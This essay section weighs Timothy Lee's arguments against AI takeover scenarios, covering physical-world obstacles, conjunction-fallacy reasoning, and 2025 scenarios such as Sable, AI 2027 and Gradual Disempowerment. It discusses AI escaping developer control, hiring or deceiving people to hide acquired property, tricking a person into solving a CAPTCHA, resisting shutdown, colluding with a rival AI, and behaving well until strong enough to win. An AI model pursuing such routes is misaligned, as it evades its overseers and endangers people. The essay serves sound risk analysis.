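Lee gave his most concrete example in the comments on another 2023 essay in Understanding AI. A reader had pointed him to Karnofsky's claim that AI systems could develop enough military technology to overpower civilisation. Lee asked what an AI would do if it had a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million workers without bodies.

An AI system could try to build a factory for killer robots. In most of the developed world it would need a permit, and local officials would want to meet the chief executive and know what the factory was for. It would also have to recruit a large skilled workforce. Some of the workers would realise what they were making and report it, and the government would probably shut the factory down before it had made enough robots to be dangerous.

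The AI could move to a remote Pacific island, but it would first have to build ports and airports, which might take years. The US government would probably notice the deliveries. Or the AI could pay people to set up small secret workshops around the world. These might produce a lot of small arms, but Lee thinks a global war would also need heavy equipment from larger plants. He admits that a superintelligent AI might think of something he can't.

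Karnofsky imagines hundreds of millions of AI workers rather than one million, but this makes little difference to Lee's example. More workers could design the robots faster, but a factory would be no easier to hide.

In his 2025 review, Lee divides Yudkowsky and Soares's argument into three claims: people are on course to build superhuman AI, it will gain great power over the physical world, and nobody knows how to make it use that power well. He calls the second claim the weakest. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could quickly learn to design new forms of life, and they describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood.

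Lee responds with their own claim that nobody could have predicted the peacock's tail, because evolution, like AI training, produces results too complex to foresee. He thinks a superintelligence would have the same trouble predicting how a new organism would behave, and would need slow experiments to find out. This is a strong objection to the idea that it could design life in a week. But people can gain power from things they don't understand. Engineers built ChatGPT by training it until it did what they wanted, without understanding how it works inside.

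Lee also argues that chess players start with equal pieces, whereas a rogue AI would start with far fewer resources than governments and large companies. Scientists such as Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but the political leaders who controlled the resources kept power. The comparison has limits because these scientists were not trying to take over and could not make millions of copies of themselves.

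### Ways around the obstacles

An AI might be able to act in the physical world through people, without its own factory. One reader of the 2023 essay pointed out that a person can earn money remotely and use it to hire people in cities they will never visit. An AI could do the same, and businesses would strongly resist a rule against letting AI spend money. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky describes a more elaborate version in which AI systems use payments, deception or threats to recruit people who rent servers and buy property for them. The authorities might find the danger hard to detect because the property would officially belong to humans.

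Lee doubts that AI would be good at recruiting. In the comments on Understanding AI, he wrote that people are easiest to persuade when they trust someone and can meet them face to face, while an AI starts with no friends and no face. This is a good reason to doubt that an AI could talk people into joining a rebellion, but it matters less if the AI is paying them for ordinary work. Yudkowsky and Soares mention an OpenAI model that found a way to get a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Small jobs like this would arouse less suspicion than a robot factory, though Lee could fairly reply that they wouldn't give an AI an army.

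Another reader suggested that an AI could misdirect systems that people already trust. If it took over an Amazon warehouse, the staff would go on packing whatever the computer told them to. If it took over Google Maps, it could send drivers anywhere. The reader thought an AI might use such methods to keep certain people from voting or getting to meetings. Someone, apparently Lee, replied that it is hard to see how traffic jams and swarms of consumer drones would lead to taking over the world.

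Carlsmith lists many other ways for an AI to gain power, including hacking, blackmail and political influence, but he agrees with Lee that seeking power is much easier than getting it. An AI that tried hacking would have to beat the defences of its time, new technology may need laboratories and physical experiments, and large projects are hard to hide. He also thinks an AI might gain much of its power peacefully, by selling things that people want.

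Karnofsky's default scenario avoids most of Lee's obstacles for a similar reason. He expects companies and governments to use AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, and perhaps to let it operate robots, military drones and aircraft. An AI that already controlled weapons would not need permission to build a weapons factory.

Lee seems to accept this. In what appears to be his reply below the 2023 essay, he calls it "totally plausible" that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. His solution is to keep AI from controlling weapons and other key infrastructure, though he concedes that people may lack the foresight and discipline to do so. Another reader thought this would mean giving up much of what AI and robots could do in the physical world.

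## Does resembling a film plot count against a prediction?

The strength of Lee's arguments about takeoff, goals and physical power doesn't depend on films about AI. His comparison with Hollywood is a separate argument, which readers can easily confuse with a much weaker one.

### Two arguments about films

The fact that AI takeover happens in films is a weak argument that it won't happen in real life, and Lee himself rejects it. Hollywood has also made films about comets and asteroids hitting the Earth, which can really happen.

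On the Effective Altruism Forum, the pseudonymous writer skluug goes further and defends the comparison with *The Terminator*. Skluug argues that the films and the real worry both come from the possibility that people will build AI that is more powerful than they are and doesn't share their goals. Skluug also points out that the films don't show robots that hate humanity, which is the scenario AI-risk writers often protest they aren't predicting. The military AI Skynet decides that all people are a threat, and in the sequel it fights back when its operators try to shut it down; staying switched on is the standard example of an instrumental goal.

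A film isn't evidence for a prediction either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading writer on AI risk, made a complaint much like Lee's in 2007, 17 years before Lee did. He warned that people treat films about AI as if they were historical cases. A novelist has to give the hero one particular weapon, and can't write that there was a 30 percent chance it was a sword and a 20 percent chance it was a crowbar. Anyone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has picked one very detailed possibility out of an enormous number, with no evidence that it deserves the attention.

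Lee himself argues that films leave out most of the people, time and rivals involved in real events, and that a forecast that leaves them out is probably wrong. This is more reasonable, because missing people and rivals can change what happens. But applying it means going through each scenario, finding what is missing and showing that it would change the ending. *The Imitation Game* shows why the last step matters. The film misrepresents how many people broke Enigma and how long it took them, but they did break it.

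Films don't always exaggerate the danger. As skluug notes, the war in *The Terminator* is a fairly even fight, probably because the film wouldn't work if people had no chance of winning. An AI-risk writer who copied Hollywood would give humanity better odds than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

### Required steps and alternative routes

Psychologists have found that a good story can make an event seem more probable than it is. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) describes a 1982 survey of 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average answer was 0.14 percent. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would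 suspend relations. Their average was 0.47 percent, over three times as high, although both events together can't be more probable than the suspension alone. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to believe.

Each forecaster saw only one version of the question, but people make the same mistake when they see both. Tversky and Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cared deeply about discrimination. Of them, 85 percent thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and an active feminist than to be a bank teller. People commit this error, called the conjunction fallacy, when they judge a detailed story more probable than a less detailed claim it contains.

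Each detail that a writer adds to a takeover scenario, such as a date or a weapon, makes the scenario less likely to come true but may make it more convincing to readers. This is a reason to distrust the scenario, but it doesn't show that AI takeover is unlikely. Someone could, without contradiction, give a particular scenario almost no chance of happening as written and still put the chance of AI takeover at 30 percent.

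Tversky and Kahneman also warned of the opposite error. People who judge probabilities by imagining scenarios tend to favour outcomes that follow from a series of likely steps, such as the success of a plan, and to underrate outcomes that could happen in many ways, each of them unlikely, such as the plan's failure.

Critics usually treat AI takeover as something that requires a long series of steps. If it needs ten steps and each has an 80 percent chance, the probability of all ten is:

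0.8^10 ≈ 0.11, or 11 percent

AI-risk writers tend to think there are several ways for things to go wrong, any one of which would be enough. If there are five routes and each has a 10 percent chance, the probability of at least one is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41, or 41 percent

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), from MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, makes this kind of argument for one part of the case. It says that AI has several possible advantages over people in science and engineering, such as speed and mathematical ability, and that any one of them might be enough for AI to overtake people quickly.

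Both calculations assume that the probabilities are independent, and they probably aren't. An AI that has hidden its aims from its developers is also more likely to get past whoever tries to shut it down, so the earlier steps make the later ones more probable. The routes also share causes. If training produces AI that reliably does what people want, then hacking, bribery and robot armies all become less likely. In the extreme case, where the ten steps always happen together or not at all, the first answer rises from 11 to 80 percent. If the five routes always open or close together, the second falls from 41 to 10 percent. The dependence between events can therefore matter more than whether they are steps or routes.

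Yudkowsky's *The multiple stage fallacy* gives an example from American politics. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall. By the following March Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky thinks people fail to imagine how much they would change their minds if the early stages happened. He thinks they also overlook other routes to the same outcome and avoid giving very high probabilities, so a long enough list of stages can make anything look unlikely.

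Jeff Kaufman, whom Yudkowsky criticized, had used such a list to estimate the chance that doctors could one day revive people frozen after death. Kaufman replied that his estimate for each step already assumed the earlier steps had gone well, and that he did think one route was far more likely than the others. He also wanted to see more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. He had a point, since multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, though the result can be wrong if they are estimated badly.

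People can also make the opposite mistake. TFD points out in *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* that listing many routes and slightly overestimating each one can make almost anything look likely. In the example above, cutting each route from 10 to 5 percent reduces the total from 41 to 23 percent. Small changes matter just as much for the ten steps, where raising each from 80 to 90 percent increases the total from 11 to 35 percent.

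The blogger Bentham's Bulldog used the step-by-step method in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He estimated a 90 percent chance that people will build superintelligent agents, a 30 percent chance that ordinary training will then fail to make them safe, a 30 percent chance that better methods will fail too, a 40 percent chance that nobody will shut the AI down after a near miss, and an 80 percent chance that it could then defeat humanity. Multiplying these gives 2.6 percent.

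Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that the list leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people gradually losing power to AI. Harms also thinks it is a mistake to judge each step by a general impression of what sounds reasonable. For instance, a 99 percent chance that humanity survives superintelligence each year sounds like a modest estimate, but over a hundred years it implies a 63 percent chance of catastrophe.

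AI-risk writers use the method too. Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six steps to reach his estimate of 5 percent. A low estimate also doesn't make the danger negligible. Bentham's Bulldog thought that even 2.6 percent was alarming and that the world should be doing far more about it.

### Three scenarios from 2025

Lee's comparisons suggest asking of any scenario whether everything depends on one turning point, whether one AI system dominates, and whether the machines have human motives. Three well-known works published in 2025, after his essay, differ on these questions.

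| Scenario | One turning point? | One dominant system? | Human motives? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sable story in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Partly | Yes | No |
| *AI 2027* | Partly | Mostly | No |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | No | No | No |

The middle part of Yudkowsky and Soares's book is a story about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company called Galvanic. Sable has strange preferences that nobody intended. It escapes from the company's control, gathers resources and eventually causes a pandemic. No other AI in the story is as clever as Sable, a choice that the book's website, If Anyone Builds It, defends partly as realistic.

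In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares say they chose a slow, comprehensible takeover with several stages, although they think a sudden leap to superintelligence is just as plausible. In *Why is Galvanic depicted as being insufficiently careful?*, also from If Anyone Builds It, they admit that they made Galvanic careless partly because this was "easier to write". With more careful developers, the AI would escape later and be much cleverer, which is harder to describe. They also think real companies are careless.

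This is the kind of simplification Lee suspected, but it damages the book's argument only if the argument depends on the story. Harms says the main case doesn't rest on how fast AI improves. Transformer's *Book Review* notes that Yudkowsky and Soares also say nobody can predict how a superintelligence would win. They therefore can't be offering Sable's plan as a forecast.

*AI 2027* comes closer to a forecast. In it, an American company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and its systems go from excellent programmers to superintelligence within a year. Staff then find signs that the latest system is working against them, and a small committee must decide whether to keep using it. The story splits into two endings here. Lee could fairly object that the fate of the world again depends on a handful of people.

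In the bad ending, the American AI has a weaker Chinese rival, but the rival doesn't help in the way Lee expects, because the two AIs make a deal at humanity's expense. The American AI's goals are a by-product of its training, and it has no human lust for power.

The AI Futures Project checked *AI 2027* more than a screenwriter would check a plot. It reports drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out events, and on comments from more than 100 people. It scrapped its first complete draft and started again. It later added a more hopeful alternative ending that began from roughly the same premises.

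The date in the title is also earlier than the team's best guess. Scott Alexander, one of the writers, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already moved his median estimate for an intelligence explosion to 2028, and that others on the team expected it later still. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile for speed, meaning the team thought events would probably move more slowly.

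Kulveit and colleagues describe a very different scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives them reasons to look after people. As AI takes over more of these roles, those reasons weaken. People could lose control over the economy, culture and the state without any AI planning it. This scenario does not resemble the films Lee discusses, so the comparison with Hollywood gives no reason to doubt it. To dispute it, Lee would have to rely on his separate claim that people will keep the important decisions for themselves.

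The three scenarios also weaken Lee's explanation of why people believe in AI doom. None of them relies on greedy or ambitious machines.

### Why write scenarios at all?

AI Futures Project calls its task "impossible" and compares it to predicting the course of a third world war. The team thinks the attempt is still worthwhile, just as it is worthwhile for the US military to rehearse a war over Taiwan. Writing out the whole story made the team notice questions and connections it had missed, and sometimes change its mind about how likely something was. Kokotajlo complained on the Lawfare podcast that very few people think about superintelligence through concrete stories.

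Tversky and Kahneman would partly agree. They thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that something could happen, but misleading as the main way to judge its probability.

Comparing several scenarios is also useful in practice. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure that prevents one disaster can make another more likely. For example, letting only governments and trusted companies use the best AI might reduce some dangers, but it would also concentrate power. Someone who had only the Sable story in mind could easily miss that risk.

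### Other critics of doom scenarios

Lee objects mainly that the stories are too simple. Maciej Cegłowski, in a talk published as Idle Words' *Superintelligence* (2016), objected to the reasoning behind them. He listed six premises that he thought Bostrom needed:

- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain is an ordinary physical object.
- Many other kinds of mind are possible.
- Computers can still get much faster.
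- An artificial mind would work at the speed of a computer.
- It would want to improve itself, and could do so repeatedly.

Cegłowski distrusted people who reach extreme conclusions through "a long chain of abstract reasoning". But how doubtful such reasoning is depends on its premises, and he had few objections to the first four. He objected mostly to the last two. For instance, he doubted that an AI would necessarily want to improve itself, because the cleverest person he ever met spent his time playing video games. Karnofsky's scenario largely avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on self-improvement.

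Cegłowski also recommended judging ideas partly from the outside. If visitors in strange robes argued brilliantly that a UFO was coming, he would still suspect a cult. This is close to the weak argument about films, because it relies on how an idea looks. His talk opens with a better method, which physicists used before the first atomic test. They worried that the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, and although the idea sounded absurd, they settled the question by calculation.

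Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, objected in Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* that doom depends on a long series of ifs and will not happen if any one of them proves false. He quoted the engineer Alan Winfield, who listed five and concluded that the risk was improbable. But if each of the five has an 80 percent chance, the chance of all five is 33 percent. Winfield's conclusion would require much lower figures, such as 50 percent each, which gives about 3 percent.

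Shermer added that no prediction of the apocalypse has ever come true. This is a reason for caution, but nobody would be around to record a correct prediction of human extinction. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* gives a more useful history. Between the world wars, many people expected ever more powerful weapons to destroy civilisation. Most had no particular weapon in mind, but some predicted that bombing cities would do it. Air forces did bomb cities, but civilisation survived. The essay describes many such failures, yet still accepts that each prediction needs judging on its own reasoning.

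Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), emphasise how slowly new technology spreads. They expect AI to spread through the economy at a pace similar to that of electricity, which factories took decades to use well because they had to reorganise their work around it. Fisher and Severini, in *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), think that disagreements about whether AI will transform society depend more on how people read the history of technology than on technical knowledge.

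Slow adoption might not stop gradual disempowerment, but it would give people more time to respond. It is a weaker objection to *AI 2027*, where the crucial acceleration happens inside one company, which doesn't have to wait for anyone else to adopt its technology.

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares make no predictions that anyone can test. All three run an AI company, Mechanize, and say that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world, so they have an obvious stake in the debate. They point out that nearly every chapter of Yudkowsky and Soares's book either opens with a parable or is fiction. They also reject the book's claim that people will get only one chance to make superintelligence safe. They argue that Microsoft is hard to shut down but can't take over the world, and they expect AI to pass through a similar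 stage, when people can still find and fix problems.

One commenter replied that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until AI is very capable, and that an argument can be sound before anyone has observed what it predicts. That is true, but until then other people have little way to check the argument. Even if AI's capabilities rise gradually, there may be no useful warnings, since an AI that knew it was still too weak to win would have a reason to behave well. People can check *AI 2027*, however, because it gives dates for its predictions.

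Barnett and colleagues also disagree with Lee about AI's motives. Lee thinks AI-risk writers imagine machines that are too much like people, while Barnett and colleagues think Yudkowsky and Soares imagine machines that are too alien. They describe the bad behaviour seen so far, such as blackmail and flattery, as "distinctly human". Another commenter thought the distinction mattered little, because a superintelligent human with selfish aims would be dangerous too.
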